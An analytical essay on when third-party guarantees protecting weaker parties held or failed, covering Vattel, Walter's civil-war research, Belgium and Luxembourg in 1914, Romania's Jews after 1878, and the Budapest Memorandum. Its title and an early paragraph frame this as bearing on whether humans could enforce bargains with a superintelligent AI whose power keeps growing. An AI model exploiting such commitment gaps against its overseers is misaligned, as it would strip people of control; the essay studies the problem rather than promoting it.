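# When Third-Party Guarantees of Weaker Parties Held or Failed, and What This Implies for Guarding Human Interests Against Superintelligent AI

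## What a third-party guarantee is and when it counts as kept

A third-party guarantee is a promise by an outside party to make a stronger party keep its obligations to a weaker one. European powers guaranteed the permanent neutrality of Switzerland in 1815, Belgium in 1831 and Luxembourg in 1867. Treaties have also placed religious and national minorities under the protection of foreign governments, and since the Second World War outside states have often promised to protect fighters who disarm at the end of a civil war. Some of these promises held for generations, others failed the first time anyone needed them, and some guarantors used the promise against the people they had promised to protect.

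Every guarantee involves three roles. The obligor is the stronger party, which owes something to the weaker party, the beneficiary. The guarantor is an outsider who undertakes to hold the obligor to its word. Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) gives an example from Sudan. In 1972 the southern Anya Nya rebels delayed signing the Addis Ababa agreement, which was to end their war with the government, until the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie personally guaranteed their safety while the two sides carried it out. The Sudanese government was the obligor, the rebels were the beneficiary and the emperor was the guarantor. The roles can overlap, as when both sides in a civil war have to disarm and each is both obligor and beneficiary.

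People now ask whether anyone could act as guarantor, as the emperor did, between humanity and a superintelligent AI, a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The question arises because humans would be the weaker party to any agreement and could not enforce it themselves. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) argues that bargains between people and AI systems would be hard to trust even if the systems had only human-level power, since that power would keep growing after the bargain.

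### Alliances, protectorates, mediators and assurances

In *The Law of Nations*, the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel (1758) described guarantees in terms that still fit most cases. When the parties to a treaty do not trust one another to observe it, they ask a powerful sovereign to see that they do, by force if necessary. Vattel put strict limits on this duty. The guarantor may not step in unasked, because the treaty belongs to the parties, who may relax or cancel it. If they change it without the guarantor's consent, the guarantor is released from its promise. It owes help only to a party that cannot get justice by its own efforts, and it may first examine the complaint and refuse if it is ill-founded. Vattel also distinguished a guarantor from a surety, who must pay a debt if the debtor does not. A guarantor owes only its best efforts to make the party bound by the treaty keep its promise.

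An alliance has no obligor in this sense. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's members treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all, but the possible attacker has made no promise for them to enforce. Vattel drew much the same distinction. Most European powers had "guaranteed" the Pragmatic Sanction, which regulated the succession to the emperor Charles VI's dominions, and Vattel thought this should be called an alliance to maintain a rule of succession.

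People often ignore the distinction between a guarantee and an alliance, and current talk of "security guarantees" for Ukraine mostly means something like an alliance. This can confuse the roles of the states involved. *"Security Guarantees" for Ukraine* (Public International Law and Policy Group, 2025) describes a proposal at the Istanbul talks of March 2022 for a coalition of states to give Ukraine a promise modelled on NATO's Article 5. Russia, the state Ukraine feared, insisted on being one of the guarantors, which would have given it a say in whether anyone came to Ukraine's aid.

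A protectorate is an agreement between two states, with no third party. The stronger state protects the weaker one, and Vattel lists what the weaker state usually gives in return, such as tribute, troops or help in the protector's wars. He thought a state could accept these terms and remain sovereign so long as it kept the right to govern itself, though in many later protectorates the protector also took over foreign affairs. A mediator is an outsider who helps the parties find terms, and whose job can end when they sign. A guarantor's job begins at about that point.

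A mere assurance, in which outsiders express support for an obligation without undertaking to compel anyone to meet it, is the hardest case to tell apart from a guarantee. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect the sovereignty and borders of Ukraine, which was giving up the nuclear weapons left on its territory when the Soviet Union collapsed. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the talks, explained the wording at a Brookings panel, transcribed as *The Budapest Memorandum at 20* (2014). He said that to an American, a guarantee means a commitment of military force and an assurance means something less. Ukrainian and Russian each have a single word for both. So in January 1994, while the diplomats were finishing an earlier statement that already contained the assurances, Pifer got the heads of the Ukrainian and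 Russian delegations to agree that the word would have the weaker English meaning.

Pifer believed that Kyiv understood this, but Leonid Kuchma, the Ukrainian president who signed the memorandum, later recalled thinking that his country had guarantees and did not need an army. Oleksandr Zaytsev, a Ukrainian scholar on the same panel, doubted that Kuchma had grasped the difference. The text alone would not have settled the matter. Beyond their pledges of restraint, the signatories bound themselves only to consult one another and, if someone used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, to go to the UN Security Council. But NATO's members also leave their response largely open, as Pifer pointed out. A promise is a guarantee when the guarantor has undertaken to compel the obligor and the other two parties know it.

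### Why an outsider can help

Promises between enemies can fail even when both sides mean them. A commitment problem arises when nobody believes a promise because its maker will later have both the power and a reason to break it. Civil wars are the clearest case. Two states that make peace each keep an army and a border, so a state that is cheated is often not much worse off than it was during the war. The sides in a civil war have to merge into one state with one army, so by complying, each gives up the means to punish or survive cheating. A government may sincerely offer its rebels safety, but the rebels can see that nothing will hold it to the offer once they have disarmed. Walter argues that they therefore keep fighting even when the two sides have resolved every issue in dispute.

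Walter argues that the sides cannot design a safe enough transition by themselves. If they disarm in stages, each side eventually becomes too weak to defend itself, and its opponent need only wait for that moment. Even a plan that is 95 per cent safe carries a one-in-twenty risk of annihilation, which people in that position tend not to accept. Shared institutions don't solve the problem either, because they are new and untried and are staffed by former officials of the two warring sides.

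An outsider with its own army does not go through this period of weakness. It can punish a breach after the beneficiary has lost the ability to do so, and if the obligor expects that, it no longer gains more by cheating than by keeping the bargain. Walter concedes that a guarantee will not end a war the combatants would rather continue. A guarantee also shifts part of the commitment problem to the guarantor, because the disarmed beneficiary now depends on an outsider who may later find its promise a nuisance.

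Walter therefore sets three requirements for a guarantor whom the parties can believe.

- The guarantor must have a self-interest in upholding the promise, such as a strategic position, investments, an alliance or an old colonial tie. Vattel had already observed that princes seldom guarantee a treaty unless they have an indirect interest in it or a particular friendship with a party.
- The guarantor must have enough force to punish whichever side breaks the treaty, and be willing to use it. Walter thinks that this takes strength at least equal to the violator's, and cites Britain's position in Zimbabwe and Ethiopia's in Sudan.
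- The guarantor must give a visible signal of resolve, one that a bluffer would find too expensive. It can station enough troops to stop an attack, or a smaller force at a border or arms depot as a trip wire, so that an attacker cannot avoid a clash with the guarantor. It can also get approval from its own government in advance for further action.

Walter tested the theory on forty-one civil wars and graded guarantees by how much the guarantor had committed. A public promise by the guarantor's leader or envoy counted as weak, at least 500 soldiers in place before the parties began to carry out the treaty as moderate, and at least 10,000 as strong. The promise did not have to be explicit. Walter counts the 30,000 troops that Syria sent to Lebanon in 1976 as a credible threat to act, although their rules of engagement were vague.

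None of the three requirements involves goodwill. A guarantor can have a strong interest in a settlement and overwhelming force while caring very little what happens to the beneficiary.

### Two conditions

A pair of inequalities makes it easier to see how these pieces fit together. They are an illustrative device. Nobody has measured the quantities, and the numbers below are invented. The first is the compliance condition. The obligor keeps its word when

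m × e × L > G

where m is the chance that someone detects a breach, e is the chance that the guarantor enforces the promise once that happens, L is what the obligor loses if it does, and G is what the obligor gains by the breach. Take m = 0.5, e = 0.4, L = 10 and G = 3. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, which is less than 3, so the obligor breaks its word. If better monitoring raises m to 0.9, the expected penalty becomes 3.6 and the obligor complies. The tipping point is at m = 0.75.

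Because the terms multiply, the expected penalty is zero if any one of them is zero. If the obligor is certain that the guarantor will do nothing, e is zero, and so is the expected penalty, however good the surveillance. Better monitoring can also be insufficient when e is above zero, because detection cannot be more than certain. With e and L as before and a gain of 4, certain detection yields an expected penalty of exactly 4, which does not exceed the gain.

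This is a reason to distinguish monitoring from enforcement, as Dwyer (2017) does in *Window for Peace*. Her definition of a third-party guarantee is narrower than the one used here. It covers only peace operations that reassure the sides in a civil war while they take dangerous steps such as disarming. She separates operations that monitor compliance from those with authority to use force. The United Nations agreed to monitor and verify demobilisation under both the Angolan peace agreement of 1991 and the Mozambican one of 1992. Peace followed in Mozambique, but war resumed in Angola. The promise to monitor was much the same in both countries, so something else must explain the difference.

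The second inequality is the enforcement condition. The guarantor acts when

p × (S + R) > C

where p is the chance that enforcement succeeds, S is the guarantor's own stake in the outcome, R is the reputation it would lose by standing aside, and C is the cost of acting. With p = 0.6, S = 5, R = 3 and C = 4, the left side is 4.8 and the guarantor acts. If the obligor grows stronger and p falls to 0.4, the left side is 3.2 and the guarantor stays at home, although it cares exactly as much as before.

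The formula multiplies reputation by the chance of success, which is open to dispute because it assumes that a guarantor who fights and loses gets no credit for trying. If the attempt alone preserved the guarantor's reputation, the sum in the second example would be 0.4 × 5 + 3 = 5, and the guarantor would act after all. A failed attempt probably preserves some of that reputation. How much it preserves matters most when the obligor is very strong, because p is then small and reputation may be the guarantor's main remaining reason to act.

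The two conditions connect through e, the obligor's guess about whether the enforcement condition will hold when the time comes. An obligor that wrongly thinks the guarantor is bluffing may breach even when the guarantor is prepared to fight, which is why Walter insists on a visible signal. Neither inequality accounts for a ruler who keeps a treaty because he thinks himself bound by it, which Vattel regarded as the normal duty of sovereigns. Such rulers exist, but a beneficiary who could count on one would have little need for a guarantor.

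### Four outcomes

A guarantee is tested when the obligor breaks its promise, or visibly prepares to, and the beneficiary looks to the guarantor for help. Otherwise it counts as *never tested*.

A guarantee was *tested and upheld* if the guarantor responded with measures that could make the obligor relent. A diplomatic protest alone does not count. If the obligor actually breached its obligation, the compliance condition failed but the enforcement condition held, and the beneficiary may still have suffered terribly in the meantime. A guarantor that fights and loses has kept its promise in Vattel's sense, because it gave its best endeavours. Whether the guarantor kept its word is therefore a separate question from whether the beneficiary came through safely.

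A guarantee was *tested and abandoned* if the guarantor did nothing of consequence. Guarantors rarely admit to this. France had guaranteed the Pragmatic Sanction but then backed the house of Bavaria against Charles VI's heiress, arguing that a guarantee cannot impair the rights of third parties. Vattel accepted the principle but left open whether the French court had applied it justly. His own rules give a reluctant guarantor several similar excuses, since it can always judge that the complaint is ill-founded or that the beneficiary can help itself. A refusal therefore doesn't prove abandonment until one has checked whether the complaint was sound.

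The last possibility is that the guarantor *used the guarantee against the beneficiary*, treating its promise as a licence to take territory, extract concessions or run the weaker party's affairs. Vattel warned that a powerful sovereign might use a guarantee as a pretext to make itself the arbiter of its neighbours' affairs. The enforcement condition does not protect against this, because a guarantor with a large stake in a country is more likely to act but may well want to control that country.

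Of the four, the guarantee that nobody ever tested is the hardest to judge. Imagine two obligors who both keep their word for fifty years. The first would gain 3 by a breach, but an expected penalty of 3.6 deters it. The second would gain nothing by a breach and would have behaved the same way without a guarantor. Their records look identical from outside, but the guarantee succeeded only with the first.

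Archives sometimes settle whether a guarantee prevented a breach, if they show that the obligor planned one and dropped the plan for fear of the guarantor. A breach soon after the guarantor weakens or withdraws is also good evidence that the guarantee had been working. Without such evidence, the record could be biased in either direction. Dwyer finds that outsiders are readier to give a guarantee when they believe the parties already prefer a settlement to more fighting, which would fill the record with easy cases. But parties who trust each other do not usually seek a guarantor.

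## The guarantor's own interest in the promise

Walter's first requirement for a guarantor was self-interest. A guarantor's interest is whatever it would lose by letting the obligor break its word. This may be a material or strategic stake, such as a coast, a trade route or an ally, or its reputation for keeping promises. The guarantor may also feel sympathy for the beneficiary, often because they share a religion or nationality. The stake S in the enforcement condition includes both strategic interest and sympathy, but the historical record suggests that they do not matter equally.

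### Sympathy and kinship

Guarantors moved only by sympathy have rarely done more than protest. *The Westphalian Model and Minority-Rights Guarantees in Europe* (Krasner and Froats, 1996) traces a long series of promises that the great powers extracted on behalf of minorities. An 1858 agreement, guaranteed by the powers, promised equality to Jews in what would become Romania, but the Romanian constitution of 1866 let only Christians apply for nationality. Britain and France protested, and Romania ignored them. At the Congress of Berlin in 1878, the powers made equality for all faiths a condition of recognising Romania's independence. They recognised it in 1880, after Romanian officials declared that a Jew could become a citizen. But each applicant needed a separate act of parliament, and only 200 of 269,000 Jews obtained citizenship.

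The same congress made the powers responsible for overseeing reforms in the Armenian territories of the Ottoman Empire. Massacres began in 1894. The powers protested, and in 1909 Britain sent two warships, but the killing continued. Krasner and Froats conclude that the powers went beyond protest only where it suited their strategic interests. Some of the concern was real, since reports of atrocities against Bulgarians had stirred British opinion and Jewish groups lobbied hard over Romania. But the powers seldom acted on that concern when doing so required even a moderate sacrifice. When Russia ended Polish autonomy after the revolt of 1830, Britain took no significant action because it did not want Russia as an enemy.

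Kinship worked better in Germany after the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which protected Catholics and Protestants in each other's territories. When a Catholic ruler expelled Protestants, as the archbishop of Salzburg did in 1731, Protestant rulers in the north typically retaliated against their own Catholics. Krasner and Froats think that rulers often honoured such bargains because they feared for their co-religionists abroad. The ease of retaliation probably mattered as much as sympathy, since a prince could retaliate at home, without an army, against people he cared little about. Kinship can also make a state want the land where its kin live, as some kin states later did.

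### Belgium and Luxembourg in August 1914

The best test of strategic interest comes from the first week of August 1914. The great powers, including Britain and Prussia, had guaranteed the neutrality of Belgium in 1839, renewing a promise of 1831, and that of Luxembourg in 1867. German troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August and Belgium on 4 August. Britain declared war over Belgium that same day but did nothing of consequence for Luxembourg. In the terms used earlier, the Belgian guarantee was tested and upheld, although Germany occupied most of the country for four years, while Britain abandoned Luxembourg.

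One explanation is strategic, since Belgium lies across the sea from England. On 3 August 1914, the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the House of Commons that if France lost the war and Belgium, the Netherlands and Denmark then fell under the same domination, one power would control the coast opposite Britain, according to Hansard (1914), the official record of Parliament's debates. Luxembourg has no coast, and when the Commons discussed its guarantee in June 1867, Hansard records a member saying that nobody could claim British interests would suffer if France or Germany took it.

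The other explanation is the wording of the two promises. In 1867 France and Prussia were close to war over Luxembourg, where Prussia kept a garrison. Prussia agreed to withdraw it if the powers placed the country's neutrality under a "collective guarantee". Lord Stanley, the British foreign secretary, disliked any new guarantee and hesitated for two or three days before accepting. A month after the signing he told the Commons that the promise was a case of "limited liability". The guarantors might have to act together, but Britain would not have to act alone if the others refused.

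His father, the prime minister Lord Derby, gave the House of Lords a fuller definition, recorded in Hansard for 4 July. A several guarantee obliges each guarantor to do its utmost by itself. A collective guarantee binds the guarantors as a body, so if they disagree, none of them has to go to war. Derby's best evidence was a pair of treaties from 1856. Seven powers, including Turkey, had guaranteed the Ottoman Empire "in common", and about a fortnight later Britain, France and Austria signed a second treaty guaranteeing it "jointly and severally". The second treaty would have been pointless if the first had already bound each of them individually.

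This reading made Luxembourg's guarantee almost empty, because its likely invaders, France and Prussia, were themselves guarantors. Derby said in the debate of 20 June, also in Hansard, that if either of them violated Luxembourg's neutrality, the others would not be obliged to act. Lord Houghton objected that the treaty would then promise help only when help was impossible. Lord Granville wondered why Prussia had been ready to fight for a promise worth so little. Lord Clarendon sided with Derby and regarded Belgium's guarantee as individual and Luxembourg's as collective, though he thought the collective guarantee still bound the powers in honour.

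So both explanations predict what Britain did in 1914. Several pieces of evidence help to separate them.

Most of Belgium's guarantors had already failed to act on their promise. In 1832 Belgium asked them to enforce the previous year's territorial settlement against the Dutch king. Derby, who described the guarantee as binding each power separately, reminded the Lords that Prussia, Russia and Austria had refused to use force, while France and Britain had sent ships and troops. Binding each guarantor separately was therefore not enough to make each of them act.

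British ministers were also unsure in 1914 what the Belgian treaty obliged them to do. Lewis Harcourt, the colonial secretary and an organiser of the Cabinet's peace party, kept notes that Young published in *Lewis Harcourt's Journal of the 1914 War Crisis*. On 29 July the Cabinet asked whether the guarantee was joint or several and whether Britain had to observe it if others did not. The government's lawyers had thought it several in 1870, but the ministers did not treat this as decisive. According to Young, in *The Asquith Cabinet and the Decision to send an Expeditionary Force*, they decided that the question of defending Belgium was "rather one of policy than of legal obligation".

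Harcourt's entry for 2 August records that he and other opponents of war agreed that they would not fight if the German army merely crossed Belgium on its way to France. They would, however, treat a lasting threat to Belgian independence, such as an occupation, as a vital British interest. The ministers based this distinction on what they thought Britain stood to lose, not on the treaty, since both actions would breach Belgium's neutrality.

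The same day, the Cabinet authorised Grey to promise that the navy would protect the French coast if the German fleet attacked it, although the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, was assuring the opposition that Britain had no obligation to give France military or naval help. Here Britain acted on a strategic interest without any guarantee. Luxembourg, by contrast, hardly came up in the discussion. In a note reproduced in From the Heart of Europe's *Asquith's notes, 2 August 1914 (end of this series)*, Asquith recorded the invasion of Luxembourg and then told the German ambassador that Germany could keep Britain out of the war by not invading Belgium and not sending its fleet into the Channel against France.

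This evidence favours the strategic explanation, but strategy was not Britain's only reason for fighting. A German victory over France would have threatened Britain whichever route the army took, yet on 31 July Harcourt was confident that the Cabinet would never join the war. He did note that their treaty obligations to Belgium made his colleagues uneasy. Young credits the historian Isabel Hull with restoring attention to the legal side of the decision, and Catriona Pennell with showing how strongly Belgium affected popular opinion. The treaty probably gave reluctant ministers and voters a reason to fight that the balance of power had not.

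The wording may also have made Luxembourg easier to abandon. Britain had told the world in 1867 that it need not act alone, so it lost little reputation by standing aside. But interest shaped that reading too. Prussia proposed the phrase "collective guarantee" because it wanted a stronger promise than Stanley had first offered, and British ministers, who had almost no stake in Luxembourg, interpreted it narrowly. Showing whether wording or interest was decisive would require a case in which Britain had given a collective guarantee to a country it badly needed to keep out of German hands, and no such case arose in 1914. Derby had also pointed out in 1867 that Britain could not put enough troops on the Continent to protect Luxembourg, which lowers the chance of success, p, whatever the treaty's wording.

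### France on the League Council

A guarantor can also have an interest in not enforcing the promise. After the First World War, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia signed treaties to protect their minorities, and the League of Nations guaranteed the treaties. Members of a minority could petition the League, but only a member of its Council could formally bring a breach before the Council. France, which held a permanent Council seat, wanted the four states as allies against Germany and signed pacts with Poland in 1921, Czechoslovakia in 1924, Romania in 1926 and Yugoslavia in 1927.

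Many of those who complained were Germans or Hungarians, whose kin states wanted to revise the new borders. Krasner and Froats note that the leaders of Poland, Romania and Yugoslavia believed the victors had forced the treaties on them. If France had pressed the complaints, it would have antagonised its own allies and helped Germany's case against them.

In 1929 the German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, sought stronger supervision of the minority treaties. His French counterpart, Aristide Briand, resisted, and the League Council agreed only to modest procedural changes. In September 1934 Poland announced that it would no longer cooperate with the League's supervision. Louis Barthou, by then the French foreign minister, objected that a state could not release itself from such a treaty on its own authority, but France took the matter no further.

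The enforcement condition can represent this with a negative stake. Suppose that France would lose 5 by weakening its allies, so S = −5, and that its reputation as a guarantor is worth 3, so R = 3. Then S + R is −2, and multiplying it by any chance of success cannot make it exceed a positive cost. A higher chance of success increases the expected loss, because France would be more likely to harm its allies. A guarantor with too little interest might still act if someone else bore the cost or the obligor weakened, but France would have needed a different foreign policy.

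The effect of the French alliances on the result is less clear. Britain had no such alliances in eastern Europe, yet it too preferred modest reform in 1929. British indifference and France's conflict of interest led to much the same policy, so the minorities might have fared little better if France had been a neutral member of the Council.

### Whether reputation is enough

This account may give too little weight to reputation. If a great power breaks one promise, people may doubt its others, so it could be rational for it to fight for a country it has no other reason to defend. The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument about American commitments in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and British statesmen had made it long before. In 1867 Lord Russell reported that people in Prussia, having heard Derby's explanation, were saying it was no use to sign a treaty with England. Grey told the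 Commons in 1914 that Britain would sacrifice its "good name and reputation before the world" by standing aside.

The political scientist Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that a state that backs down may not acquire the reputation for weakness it fears. Drawing on crises before the First World War, he argued that observers tend to attribute an adversary's retreat to circumstances, such as their own strength, rather than to a weak character. Daryl Press found in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in the crises of the late 1930s and the Cold War disputes over Berlin and Cuba judged an opponent mainly by its present power and what it had at stake, and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before.

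Later statistical work found stronger evidence that reputation matters. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) found that states that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges. Douglas Gibler's *The Costs of Reneging* (2008) found that leaders who had broken alliance commitments were less likely to form new alliances. Both results are correlations and may overstate the effect of reputation. For example, a state that backs down may simply be weak, and weakness would invite new challenges even if nobody remembered the retreat. The case studies may understate the effect, because leaders in a grave crisis gather a lot of new information about their opponent and rely less on its record.

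Much of the disagreement matters more for the obligor's decision than for the guarantor's. A guarantor will accept losses to protect its reputation if its leaders believe they have one to lose, and Press found that leaders worried about their own credibility even though they gave little weight to other states' records. So R can be large in the enforcement condition even if Mercer is right. The compliance condition depends on e, the obligor's estimate that the guarantor will act, and a good record may raise e much less than guarantors suppose. Britain had acted for Belgium in 1832 and again in 1870, when it obtained fresh promises from France and Prussia to respect Belgian neutrality, but Germany still invaded in 1914. Harcourt noted a Reuters report that opinion in Berlin expected British intervention to come too late. If the report was accurate, that opinion was a judgement about armies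 and timetables rather than about Britain's record.

It is hard to find a guarantor that accepted heavy losses for the sake of its reputation alone. Grey appealed to both honour and interest, and he quoted William Gladstone, prime minister in 1870, who had denied that a guarantee binds a guarantor regardless of its position when the time comes to act. When Britain had made a promise but had little at stake, as in Luxembourg, it interpreted the promise in a way that let it stay out. Stanley gave the Commons another example in 1867, when he said that Britain had been a party to the arrangements made for Poland but had not gone to war when others broke them.

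### A guarantor with no stake and a perfect record

A guarantor that cares nothing for the beneficiary or its territory but has never broken a promise has a stake S of zero, so it acts when p × R > C. If its reputation R is worth 5 and its chance of success p is 0.6, then p × R is 3, and the guarantor keeps any promise that costs less than 3 to enforce.

The guarantor's perfect record gives it more to lose than a guarantor known to default occasionally, so R may well be higher than 5. But a reputation is worth only what the guarantor hopes to gain from being believed later. If enforcement threatened to ruin the guarantor, it would have few later bargains to protect. An obligor that understood this would wait until enforcement would badly harm the guarantor, and the record would stay perfect until then. The guarantor might even keep it perfect afterwards by interpreting the promise as Derby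 did, since it would have no stake of its own in a stricter reading.

The one advantage of a disinterested guarantor is that it is unlikely to exploit the beneficiary. Stanley thought Britain had carried weight in the Luxembourg talks of 1867 because everybody knew it wanted nothing for itself. A beneficiary facing only small, easily countered breaches might reasonably choose a disinterested guarantor. If the obligor could commit a large breach, the beneficiary would need a guarantor that would itself lose something from it. Britain met both needs unusually well in Belgium, because it wanted to keep every other great power off the Belgian coast and had no wish to take the coast for itself.

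## The balance of power and how it changes after signing

A guarantor may want to keep its promise badly and still lack the means. The balance of power that matters is what the guarantor can do to the obligor where and when the breach happens, and overall strength is a poor guide to that. Britain had the world's strongest navy in both 1832 and 1867. The navy was useful against the Dutch king in 1832 because his country depended on its ports, but it could not protect landlocked Luxembourg in 1867.

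This local balance mainly affects p in the enforcement condition, p × (S + R) > C. A guarantor with a stake (S) of 4, a reputation (R) worth 1 and a cost of acting (C) of 3 acts if p is 0.8 but not if it is 0.2.

The guarantor stops acting once p falls to 0.6. Suppose that p starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.1 each year as the obligor grows stronger. The guarantor would still act after one year but not after two, so an obligor that foresees this has to comply for only two years. The wait might be shorter, because a stronger obligor can also do more damage, which raises C while p is falling.

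### The timing problem

A guarantor's leverage over the obligor includes the benefits it can withhold as well as the force it can use. Krasner and Froats point out that the would-be rulers of new states accepted minority rights because they wanted something from stronger states, above all recognition of their independence. Recognition is hard to take back, because withdrawing it from a Balkan state would have left the great powers with no government there to deal with on other matters. The great powers' leverage was therefore greatest just before they recognised a state and dropped as soon as they had. The new states also grew stronger after independence, which made force harder to use against them and threats less believable.

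The compliance condition, m × e × L > G, shows the effect of the drop. Suppose the powers are certain to notice a breach (m = 1) and have a 0.8 chance of responding (e = 0.8), and the obligor gains 3 by breaching (G = 3). Before recognition, the powers can respond by refusing it, and the obligor would lose 10 (L = 10), so the expected penalty is 8. Afterwards they can only protest and be unfriendly, and the obligor would lose 2 (L = 2), so the expected penalty is 1.6. The obligor therefore keeps its word until recognition and then breaks it, even though the powers are as watchful and as ready to respond as before.

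### Romania after the Treaty of Berlin

Romania is a good test of this because equality for all faiths was an explicit condition of recognition. But Article 44 of the Treaty of Berlin (1878), which set the condition, did not say whether Romania's Jews were Romanian nationals. The negotiators knew about this gap, because the Italian delegate, Count de Launay, proposed adding a sentence that would automatically make Jews in Romania Romanian nationals if they had no foreign nationality. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, who was presiding, did not want to reopen what the congress had settled, and the delegates only recorded the proposal in their minutes.

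The condition outraged many Romanian politicians and writers. Yad Vashem's *Roots of Romanian Antisemitism* quotes the philosopher Vasile Conta, who told parliament in 1879 that Romanians would die as a nation if they did not fight the Jews. In October 1879 parliament amended the constitution so that religion no longer barred anyone from citizenship. But the state treated Jews as foreigners, and the amendment required each applicant to live in the country for ten years, prove that he was useful to it, and obtain his own act of parliament. Parliament could waive the ten years for some applicants, such as founders of large businesses. It could naturalise people as a group only if they had served in the recent war of independence.

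Romania had sent an envoy to the western capitals that summer to persuade governments to accept the new clause in place of Article 44. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Berlin Congress*, Austria had no objection because a separate treaty already protected its own Jewish subjects, and France gave way on the assumption that Romania would emancipate its Jews gradually.

Germany held out for longer, mainly because of Romanian railway bonds. A German contractor had failed to pay the interest on them, and Bismarck used the dispute over the Jews to press Romania into compensating the German investors. The Romanian parliament ratified a settlement on 2 February 1880. Germany, Britain and France recognised Romania on 20 February, and Britain signed its first commercial treaty with the country immediately afterwards.

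In its note granting recognition, the British government told Romania that the new clause did not completely fulfil the treaty, but that it trusted the Romanians to do better over time. Three days later, according to Hansard, the chancellor of the exchequer told the Commons that Romania had changed its constitution in conformity with Article 44.

The timing problem explains only part of the failure, because the powers did use their leverage at its peak, withholding recognition for a year and a half. But they used much of it to obtain a railway settlement and a trade treaty, and accepted a promise to the Jews that was already nearly empty. The guarantors' interests explain this, as they did for Luxembourg.

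Krasner and Froats's figure of 200 new citizens among 269,000 Jews appears to leave out about 880 Jewish veterans whom parliament naturalised together. JTA's *Citizenship of at Least 40000 Jews to Be Revoked*, a news agency report from the late 1930s, also gives a figure of about 200, for people whom parliament naturalised by individual vote in the forty years before the First World War. With the veterans included, the total is a little under 1,100, or about 0.4 per cent of the Jewish population. The population figure is also uncertain, since the census found about 267,000 Jews in 1899 but only 241,000 in 1912, after many had emigrated. Even so, almost all Romanian Jews remained foreigners in law.

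Romania could move quickly when it wanted new citizens. Sâmbrian and Sâmbrian-Toma, two scholars at the University of Craiova, contrast the procedure for Jews with a March 1880 law that gave citizenship to the Muslims of the newly acquired province of Dobrogea about a month after recognition.

Over the next two decades, Romanian parliaments passed a series of laws against "foreigners" that fell mainly on Jews. Jewish children had to pay school fees, and their share of state primary school pupils fell from 15.5 per cent in 1891 to 5.5 per cent in 1900. By the 1900s, Krasner and Froats report, almost 90 per cent of Romanian emigrants to the United States were Jews. Parliament passed these laws in public, so the powers could easily detect the breach. They protested occasionally but without effect, partly because most of the powers had come to see Romania as a possible ally.

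Romania also argued that the powers had lost their right to intervene when they recognised it. The treaty gave this argument some support, since Article 44 made recognition conditional but provided for no supervision afterwards. Learoyd (2019), in *British Policy and the Protection of Minorities 1878-1939*, attributes the treaty's failure to protect minorities to the lack of a formal mechanism for outside intervention. But the treaty's article on the Armenians made the powers responsible for supervising the Ottoman reforms, and the Armenians fared much worse. A right to supervise probably did little good without some means of making the obligor comply.

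The powers kept a little leverage. In 1902 a new Romanian law threatened to stop Jewish craftsmen from working. The United States protested, and Britain proposed that the powers protest jointly. Germany and Russia refused, but Romania backed down over the law before it knew that the plan had failed. The episode suggests that united powers could still have stopped particular measures, although Romania conceded nothing on citizenship.

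The strongest evidence for the timing problem came after the First World War, when Romania needed the victorious Allies to recognise its much larger borders. According to Yad Vashem, the Allies made recognition conditional on granting citizenship to Jews en masse. The minority treaty of December 1919 repeated de Launay's sentence of 1878 almost exactly, obliging Romania to accept as nationals, without any formality, all Jews on its territory who had no other nationality. This time Romania complied, but in the late 1930s Octavian Goga's government stripped tens of thousands of Jews of their citizenship by decree.

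Romania's compliance thus rose and fell twice with the powers' leverage, although the second fall may have had other causes, such as the rise of Nazi Germany and of Romania's own fascist movements. Outside pressure may also have raised G, the gain from breaking the promise. According to Yad Vashem, foreign support for Jewish citizenship convinced many Romanians that Jews were using outside powers to limit the country's sovereignty. Politicians could therefore gain support at home by defying the treaty.

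### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine, the weaker party, had leverage and gave it up. When the Soviet Union collapsed, it left about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads in Ukraine, along with the missiles and bombers to deliver them. The United States and Russia both wanted the warheads moved to Russia. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine did not have a usable deterrent, but it could bargain as long as the warheads stayed on its soil.

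The December 1994 memorandum gave Ukraine only an assurance in return. Its operative verbs are "reaffirm", "respect", "refrain", "seek" and "consult", and none obliges one signatory to act against another.

The parties handled the physical exchange much more carefully. A January 1994 statement committed Russia to deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months, and Ukraine to send at least 200 warheads to Russia in the same period. If either side had stopped, the other could have stopped too. The exchange worked, and the last warhead left Ukraine in 1996. But Russia's promise to respect the border had to last indefinitely, and after 1996 Ukraine had nothing left to withhold.

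In February and March 2014, Russian troops seized Crimea, where Russia already had a large force at the naval base it leased in Sevastopol. Ukraine asked for consultations under the memorandum. The American, British and Ukrainian foreign ministers met in Paris on 5 March, but the Russian foreign minister, who was also in the city, did not attend. President Vladimir Putin argued that the change of government in Kyiv had created a new state, with which Russia had signed no binding documents. The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions, which did not reverse the annexation.

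Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022. President Joe Biden had already ruled out sending American troops. Western governments instead supplied weapons and money and froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The United States was far stronger than Russia overall, but Russia had nuclear weapons, and its troops were already at or over Ukraine's border. Fighting Russia directly would have risked nuclear war, which made C enormous.

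Nobody had promised to compel Russia, so these events are weak evidence about whether guarantors keep their word, and better evidence about what happens to a beneficiary that trades a lasting asset for a promise. In 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because it could not defend itself by conventional means and no Western state would guarantee its security. He was right about the lack of a guarantee, but it is less clear that Ukraine could have kept a deterrent. It would have had to gain control of the weapons and maintain them, probably under sanctions and perhaps under attack.

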